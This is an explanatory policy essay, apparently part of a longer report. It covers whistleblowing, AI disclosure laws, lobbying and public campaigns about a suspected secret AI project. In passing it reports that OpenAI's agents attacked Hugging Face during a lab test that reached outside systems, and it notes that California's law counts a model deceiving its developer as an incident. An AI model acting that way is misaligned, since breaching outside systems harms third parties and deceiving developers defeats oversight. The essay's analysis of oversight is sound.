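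Taking such records is legally dangerous. Since 2016, a federal law has given people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Like the older whistleblower laws, it may not cover a frightening experiment, because the experiment may be legal. The colleague should talk to a lawyer before copying anything, and may be able to describe where a record is without taking it, which also keeps the details of a training method away from competitors.

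The colleague may not have long to decide. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* describes how a company could use AI to monitor every staff computer, predict which employees are likely to talk and keep them away from sensitive projects. It could also divide its teams so that few people understood the whole project. Companies could then select loyal staff far more precisely than anyone imagined when they discussed the pledge in 2013. In a later comment, the post's author became more optimistic that whistleblowers could make credible claims, and advised people who might face this decision to plan ahead. They should decide what they would need to see before speaking, whom they would tell, what evidence would convince that person, and what to do if the first attempt failed.

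An employee who is unsure whether something is dangerous can also consult independent experts anonymously, without disclosing confidential information, through an organisation founded by Karl Koch. The engineer could tell the colleague about it at their next dinner without pressing for a discussion.

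## Lobbying governments for disclosure

A law could require every company that trains a model above a certain size to tell a regulator about it. The rich firm would then have to disclose its project, whereas the engineer can only ask about it. The law would also cover companies that nobody suspects, and the engineer would not have to accuse anyone. A firm that falsely denies having a secret project risks little today, but under such a law the lie would be an offence. Hiding the project would also be illegal, which would help the engineer's former colleague because many whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct.

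Lobbying means trying to persuade officials and legislators to adopt a rule like this. The rule has to settle who reports, what triggers the duty, who receives the report and how anyone checks it. A duty that begins when a company releases a model doesn't cover models the company keeps for its staff, and one that begins at a certain level of revenue misses a lab that sells nothing. A trigger based on the computing power used in training covers both, but it relies on the company to report how much it used, so somebody needs the authority and staff to catch false reports. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends giving the federal centre that tests AI models at least $84 million a year, about 1% of what SSI has raised.

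### What the current rules reach

| Rule | What triggers it | Undisclosed model | Stealth lab | Covert project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; companies volunteer | Only if the company offers it | Only if the lab volunteers | No |
| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ calculations; for reports on internal use, also revenue above $500 million | Yes, in summary | Serious incidents only, if the lab sells little | Bound by the law, but able to ignore it until someone finds it |
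| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same thresholds | Partly | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act | Training with more than 10²⁵ calculations, for a model meant for the EU market | Disputed | Only if it plans to sell in the EU | As in California, if it plans to sell in the EU |

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers ask the government whether a model "under development" is powerful enough to count as a covered frontier model. They can then give officials access for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It counts the 30 days back from a planned release, so it sets no date for a model that the company does not plan to release.

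Officials finished the detailed framework in August and chose not to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials had told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Companies may also have to limit their own employees' access during the review. If so, a company using a new model for research has a good reason to finish that research before submitting the model.

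California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, these summaries are due every three months or at another reasonable interval. Because internal models are about two months ahead of public ones, the public might be using a model before the state receives the summary that covers it. The law also doesn't require an independent auditor to check the company's assessment.

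The law's $500 million revenue threshold applies here too, according to BillTrack50, so SSI would not have to send these summaries however capable its models were. If it has trained a model above the computing threshold, it would still have to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Members of the public can report incidents too, so the engineer has an official to write to. But the law counts only certain deaths and injuries, actual catastrophes, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, so a list of the firm's new employees would not qualify.

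New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its most useful addition requires large developers to file a statement with the state's financial regulator before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that privately owned companies must include information about their owners. Developers must also report incidents within 72 hours and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, indicate whether an incident involved internal use.

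This early statement would be valuable for a stealth lab, but an amendment removed most stealth labs from the act's coverage. The original act applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the plan to replace this test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. A lab with SSI's $8 billion could easily meet the spending test without ever earning enough to meet the revenue test.

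The EU AI Act has a lower computing threshold and no revenue test. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a general-purpose model has taken, or will take, more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers disagree about how much this covers. On a broad reading, a model that staff in San Francisco have used for six months is still in development, so the Commission can't ask about it. The Commission's guidelines support a narrower reading, on which a company that intends to sell a very powerful model in Europe must manage the model's risks from the start of the main training run. Neither reading clearly covers a model that the company never intends to sell. The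 exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but it isn't clear whether that includes a laboratory test that accidentally reaches outside systems, as OpenAI's did when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

These rules do little about covert projects, because an owner willing to hide a data centre will also fail to report it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI came closer by requiring anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. But the threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips, and outsiders can usually find a cluster of that size anyway. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). Requiring chip sellers to report sales might work better, since they know who their customers are and have less reason than buyers to keep purchases secret.

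### The undisclosed-models loophole

In July 2026 the America First Policy Institute called the gap in federal policy the "undisclosed-models loophole". Its example was the June ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Mythos 5. Under the ban, a foreign Anthropic employee could not have used that model, but could have kept using a better successor the government hadn't heard of. The institute also worried that a foreign state might steal an undisclosed model and have better hacking tools than the American agencies defending against it.

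It proposed three remedies:

- Officials could interpret the existing voluntary framework to include undisclosed models.
- The president could require top companies to submit such models to agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Treasury.
- Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their best internal models can do, how much computing power they use and where their security is weak. This could be voluntary or compulsory.

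All three would require a company to disclose a model once it matched or beat the company's best existing model, whether or not the company planned to release it. This is a clever test because the threshold rises as models improve, and a company can't avoid it by saying that a model is unfinished. But the government's benchmarks measure hacking, so a model that was unusually good at AI research but worse at hacking than the company's best existing model could go unreported.

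Monthly reports seem the best of the three options. They would arrive soon enough to be useful even if the gap is only two months, and officials would learn about a model without companies having to hand it over. The voluntary option leaves the decision with the companies. The compulsory option would probably need a new law or a legal basis other than the June order, which disclaims any power to require approval before release.

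These remedies might not give the government the visibility into SSI that the institute says it lacks. They apply to "top" companies, and officials would have to decide that SSI was one without having seen anything it had made. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, had suggested in May that the government choose which developers to review rather than which models. It reasoned that a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and the computing power behind it. This approach would suit SSI because officials could select it for review based on its chips.

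### Secrets, small firms and the state

Companies object that disclosure could leak trade secrets. This objection is serious for reports about training methods, but much weaker for risk summaries or test scores. SB 53 also exempts companies' reports from California's public records law, as Plural Policy notes, but that means the engineer would learn almost nothing about the firm. The state will publish a yearly report on incidents from January 2027, but with the companies' names removed. The engineer would have to trust state officials to read the summaries and act on a bad one.

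Keeping the reports confidential is defensible, but it is hard to defend keeping the rules themselves confidential, as the Trump administration did in August. People can't complain that a company broke a rule if they don't know the rule. In September a coalition letter hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework.

Small firms usually object that paperwork costs them more than it costs their large rivals. California and New York responded by exempting firms with less revenue, which created the gap for stealth labs. A better rule would exempt firms that use little computing power, since a company that can pay for 10²⁶ calculations can afford the paperwork. Some of the smaller labs Nolan wrote about worried instead about being left out of the federal framework. It seems to exclude models that anyone can download, and their developers feared that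 customers would prefer rivals' "government-approved" products.

The most troubling objection is that the government might take control of the technology. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA decides which models are covered, and the America First Policy Institute describes the hacking abilities of the best models as "must-haves" for national security agencies. A rule that gives those agencies early access to every new model would therefore give them new weapons. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat quoted by Nolan, wants AI overseen by a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", rather than by the national security agencies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the August framework a "de facto licensing regime". Reports about abilities and safety tests carry less of this danger than access does, though the NSA can still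 learn from a report which model to ask for.

### What officials did next

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. These controls apply during training as well as after release, so as written they cover undisclosed models. But the accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". SSI was not among the six companies.

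On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says it was to consult public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period ending in mid-February 2027. The task force asked the president's science advisers to report on three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability".

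The part most relevant to unknown projects is a reporting system that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force's leaders warned companies against "delayed notification", but their first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. A company could ignore that warning and wait two months to report a hack without breaking a law.

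Members of Congress have made several stronger proposals. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a bill in September that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). In the House, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed independent audits and transparency reports for large developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A broader Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models but, in return, would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Depending on the final wording, California could lose its summaries on internal use. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

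### What lobbying costs

Opponents of regulation have much more money than its supporters. In August 2025 SSI's investor Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a single national policy over state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. The campaign for regulation depends partly on Anthropic, one of the companies it would regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

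Ordinary lobbying costs less than trying to influence elections. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying the federal government, though much of that had nothing to do with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million.

Money may matter less than these figures suggest. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more money had only a slight advantage. About 60% of campaigns for change failed, because it is much easier to defend an existing policy than to replace it. Safety groups lobbying for disclosure are seeking such a change. Their staff could spend years on a bill that never passes instead of doing research or helping whistleblowers.

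Another drawback of lobbying is the need to compromise. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a milder version, SB 53, followed a year later, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act only after she and the legislature agreed on changes. She said that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Precise rules and consistency between the two states' laws are reasonable aims. But the revenue test that replaced the bill's spending test was just as poor an indicator of danger,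 and it excluded the labs that outsiders know least about.

A policy tied to one party can be undone when the other takes power, as Trump's repeal of Biden's order showed. So far disclosure has not become partisan. The bills in Congress have sponsors from both parties, and the America First Policy Institute wants much of what safety groups want, though mainly because it fears China. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organisations wrote to senators to demand binding standards and compulsory audits. The signatories included the left-wing Public Citizen and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies.

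Finally, lobbyists who stress how powerful AI will be may persuade a government to build it faster, as Szilard's letter helped to do with the atomic bomb. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at MIRI, rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high if the United States runs a national project to race for control of advanced AI. There are signs of support for such a race in Washington. Executive Order 14409 refers to "global AI dominance", and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* gives American leadership in the AI race as one of the task force's two purposes.

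Safety groups probably add little to governments' interest in AI as a source of national power, because AI companies and their investors have been telling officials for years that AI will decide which country is strongest. The danger is greater when someone gives the government new information, such as evidence that one lab has a large secret lead. Asking for routine reports from every developer does not reveal anything of that kind.

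### What lobbying has changed

The state laws are the best evidence that safety advocates can change anything. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, more than six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the incidents of 2026 couldn't have prompted either law. In California, where outside groups can formally sponsor bills, the youth-led group Encode co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53.

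Companies' own interests explain part of this success. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the leading developers were already publishing much of what it requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers can comply with that part of the law by putting the required information in their usual model documents. The summaries on internal use went beyond what most companies had been disclosing, so they are the most likely example of a disclosure that companies would not have made without the advocates. Still, an analysis for the California Assembly listed the trade association TechNet among those that opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

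Events and industry explain federal policy better. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, traces Executive Order 14409 to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Mythos was dangerously good at hacking. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final version allowed 30. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its own plan for federal regulation the same week, while Sam Altman was meeting congressional leaders. The September accord followed a summer of hacking incidents at companies that signed it. It calls for outside auditors, as safety groups had, but leaves the companies to police themselves, which those groups had argued against.

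Congress has passed no law requiring AI companies to disclose their models. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included only one enacted law, which concerns intimate images published without consent.

Advocates have therefore won modest disclosure laws in two large states and little that is binding at the federal level. Their federal work may still succeed. Baumgartner and his colleagues found that when policy does change, it often changes a great deal at once. Legislators who want to act quickly after an incident also tend to use a bill somebody has already written. The senators' letter shows advocates trying to use such a moment by citing the summer's incidents and asking for specific measures. One of the simplest and most useful measures for the engineer's problem would be for New York and California to apply their rules on internal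 use to any developer that spends more than $100 million on training, whatever its revenue.

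## Public campaigns about AI risk

Legislators pay more attention to a subject when voters do, so many people who worry about AI run public campaigns instead of lobbying officials. The engineer could join them and talk about AI risk in general, telling people that AI may become hard to control, that companies use models they have not announced, and that some labs do research that no independent party checks. None of these claims is about the rich firm, and all of them would still be true if it were building a better search engine.

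People can judge a general argument about AI risk for themselves, but a public alarm about the firm requires them to trust the engineer's claim that it has a secret project. The alarm also has to persuade people before the project is finished, while general outreach can take years to work. Researchers have tested general messages several times, but none of the experiments below tested an accusation against a named company, so they apply to the engineer's case only indirectly.

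### What the experiments measured

*Paper Summary* describes an early test by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about threats to humanity. The Observatory showed 500 American and Dutch people an article or video about AI and extinction. Before and after, participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. On average, 40% added AI to their list or moved it up, ranging from 26% to 64% across the ten surveys. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

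The study had no control group, and people who answer the same question again right after reading an article about AI can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. The Observatory did not measure how long the effect lasted, but it cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. That would leave a rise of about three percentage points.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory ran a similar test on 350 Americans, described in *AI X-risk in the News*. This time it also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10, and found average rises of 0.7 to 1.5 points. An item from The Economist made 52% of its audience more aware, compared with about 30% for two items from Fox News. Participants trusted Fox News less than the other outlets, which may explain the difference, but with only 50 people per item, each percentage could be off by more than ten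 points. If trust matters this much for an argument that people can judge for themselves, it should matter even more for the engineer's accusation.

In Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, 79 of 100 Americans said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after spending about three minutes on one of four short texts and the questions that followed, and 81 said they were more supportive of regulation. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. Wilson did not measure concern beforehand. Participants reported whether the text had changed their views, choosing from three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned". The study had no control group or follow-up, and the differences between the four texts could have been due to chance. It mainly shows that very few people who read such a text say it reassured them.

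Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used a better design and far more people. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed people five headlines about either existential risk, immediate harms such as bias, or benefits, while a control group saw none. The existential risk headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in another, on a scale from 1 to 5. The effect is real but small, about 6% or 7% of the scale's range.

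Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. In one experiment, headlines about existential risk lowered people's ratings of how significant present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance. A larger experiment found no such drop, and participants in every group still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. Headlines don't seem to distract readers much. They might still distract governments and funders, who have to divide limited money and staff between present harms and existential risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats that question as open.

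In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to measure which messages would lead people to act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans repeated sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18. From each set, participants chose the messages most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs did best on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about extinction did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unconnected with their own lives.

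The study credibly shows that messages about extinction move people less than messages about jobs, but it doesn't show how many people either message would move. Nobody in the study had to contact a representative. In focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely connected this fear with politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* summarises an Oxford dissertation, based on 1,200 Americans, that suggests another reason why alarming messages may achieve little. Fear and credibility made people see more risk, but convincing them that regulation would work seemed even more important for increasing their support for it. An engineer who writes that a firm "may be building something terrible" gives readers nothing to support unless the engineer also makes a specific request, such as that the firm name an independent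 reviewer.

### From concern to pressure

By autumn 2026, concern was widespread. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Far fewer people bring up the danger unprompted. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to list three likely causes of human extinction, using a question that doesn't mention AI. Otto reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that 7% named AI in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Otto calls the method rough but thinks the rise is real. The two kinds of question aren't directly comparable, but the gap between 73% and 24% suggests that many people who say they are worried seldom think about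 the subject.

Other surveys had similar results. In one from 2023 that Wilson cites, 22% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, yet 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. When Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Politicians who hear little from voters about a subject tend to listen to companies and other organised interests. People may rank AI higher now, after the hacking incidents of 2026.

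Even a very concerned voter has little power over a particular developer. Customers can cancel a chatbot subscription, but SSI has no customers, and nobody can boycott a covert project. Public concern can influence an unknown project only through governments, investors and the people who work there, and these groups need to know what the public wants them to do.

### Crying wolf

After prominent scientists and executives warned of extinction in the spring of 2023, some people who shared their concern thought the warnings had succeeded too early. Some of them argued that AI capable of killing everyone was probably more than ten years away, so by 2028 people would have seen many benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the politicians who had talked about extinction would look silly. Those politicians would then be harder to persuade again, just as the danger became acute. Research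 on false alarms in other fields suggests a moderate effect of this kind.

Others replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody would dismiss the subject as a fad. A sceptic answered that people might worry less as systems became impressive and helpful, because they would experience the benefits and none of the predicted disasters.

So far the more optimistic view has held up better. There has been no catastrophe in three and a half years, yet more Americans name AI as a possible cause of extinction than did in 2023, and incidents like the attack on Hugging Face have given the warnings concrete examples. But it is not yet 2028, and some powerful people already call the warnings overblown. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes President Trump blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

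Warnings with dates are easy to discredit. Jacob Coxon's resignation post mentioned 2030, and the scenario AI 2027 has a year in its title. If those years pass quietly, critics will quote both, even though neither was a confident prediction. The people who worried in 2023 sensibly advised saying openly that nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive and explaining why preparations can't wait. An accusation against one firm is even easier to discredit, because a single ordinary product launch might be enough.

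### Advertising the product

Critics also argue that talk of extinction advertises AI, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and powerful products attract investors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs this argument and offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted interest and investment in AI, which then made people worry more about existential risk.

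ChatGPT probably explains most of the investment, but fear of Google had helped to create OpenAI years earlier. Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously also accept part of the criticism. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a 2025 forum post, argues that AI companies exaggerate how near AGI is in order to attract investors, and that people who fear AGI are especially likely to believe them.

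In 2026, however, a reputation for danger became a liability for AI companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fears about hacking forced the Trump administration to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company that wanted only publicity would have had good reason to say less about its models' hacking abilities.

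The objection that warnings act as advertising is more serious for an alarm about one firm than for general outreach. A rumour that a stealth lab has built something frightening draws investors' attention to that lab, perhaps just as it is looking for money, while an article about AI risk in general doesn't single out a company to back. A complaint that is only about missing oversight is unlikely to attract investors.

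### Polarisation and violence

Campaigns could also make AI risk a partisan issue. This happened with climate change in the United States, where Democrats and Republicans moved further apart even as scientists became more certain. It has not happened with AI so far. In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast.

A sharper division has been between people who worry about extinction and people who worry about present harms. In 2023 the editors of Nature wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give the editors' claim little support, at least for ordinary readers. Campaigners with these different worries can also work together. PauseAI, which wants to stop the development of the most advanced AI, organised a London march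 in February 2026 with Pull the Plug, which campaigns mainly about surveillance, misinformation and data centres.

Violence could damage a campaign more than ridicule could. After an attack on Sam Altman in April 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) described the two groups as "facing questions". Campaigners can't choose who hears their message, and a warning that names one firm and its chief executive could give an unstable person a target. That is one more reason for the engineer to criticise the firm's practices rather than its executives.

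### The open letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter asking all AI labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter appeared. No major developer announced a pause. On 30 May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

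Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the one-sentence statement to the European Parliament in September. Wilson partly credits the earlier letter for Britain's AI Safety Summit that November and for President Biden's executive order on AI. The letters probably affected what the summit was about more than whether it took place. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the summit eight days after the one-sentence statement, which suggests a connection, but he had met the heads of the same three companies a week before the statement, and ChatGPT had made governments pay attention to AI anyway.

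The public reacted less. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite both letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, made a stronger demand. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama.

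Such a ban would have stopped SSI's only project, but no major government adopted it, and nine months later Nvidia invested in the company. The statement did show that people who agree on little else could support the same demand. The organisations that wrote to senators in September 2026 were similarly varied, but that summer's incidents had given them other reasons to cooperate, so it is hard to say whether the statement helped.

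### The protests of 2026

The demonstrations of 2026 partly settled an older argument about whether to hold small protests. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* had called PauseAI's protests premature, because most people had no opinion about AI risk yet and might form their first impression from "those crazy fringe protestors". Someone involved in the protests replied that small protests are the only way to get big ones. Another participant recalled that large protests over an internet law and a German railway station had not needed months of small ones first, and thought that a movement that had not grown for many months was unlikely to start. At the time, the San Francisco protests steadily drew 25 to 40 people.

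Protests over AI grew. Futurism reported nearly 200 people outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, and Hunter's *Photos* (2026) described hundreds marching between the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July. In London, PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers in February, and Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported about 1,000 on 21 November.

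But the growth was uneven. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people on 17 September. On 20 October, activists organised walkouts in 50 American cities, but KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported only about two dozen people outside OpenAI.

Two London marches allow a crude check on the claim that concrete harms mobilise people better than extinction does. The November march demanded a pause because of risks to humanity. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and the environmental group Extinction Rebellion held another march. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed surveillance, misinformation and environmental damage but did not mention extinction. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports that hundreds of people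 attended, so this march was probably smaller than the November one. This is weak evidence because different groups organised the marches, people who march are unlike the general public, and the second march did not focus on jobs or children, the themes that did best in the message test.

The writer Robin Sloan joined the July march in San Francisco because its demand was unusually precise. According to Sloan's *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), the marchers wanted the chief executive of every major AI lab to promise to pause if every other major lab credibly did the same. This would suit firms like those in *Racing to Ruin*, which want to stop only if their rivals stop too.

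Company leaders then moved some way towards this position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international system for slowing AI down. On 12 September Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed. But they did not make the promise the marchers wanted. Trazzi, one of the organisers, pointed out that an executive who "expects" to do something has not committed to it.

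The executives spoke after the marches, but journalists who covered the change gave other reasons for it. Axios attributed the momentum to a summer of unsettling advances in AI capabilities. The Times of Israel noted that Amodei's appeal came a few days after Coxon's resignation. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, named that resignation and the Hugging Face attack as the events that caught the public's attention. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* said the employees' petition stood out from earlier letters because the signatories were so close to the work. The protesters may have encouraged some of those employees to sign, but there is no good evidence that they did.

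A conditional pause also depends on knowing who has to stop. "Every other major lab" presumably includes SSI, but its rivals could not easily tell whether it had paused, and nobody would know to include a covert project. If Anthropic and OpenAI promised to pause once all their rivals had credibly done so, a persistent rumour about one hidden lab would give both a reason to continue, even if the rumour was false.
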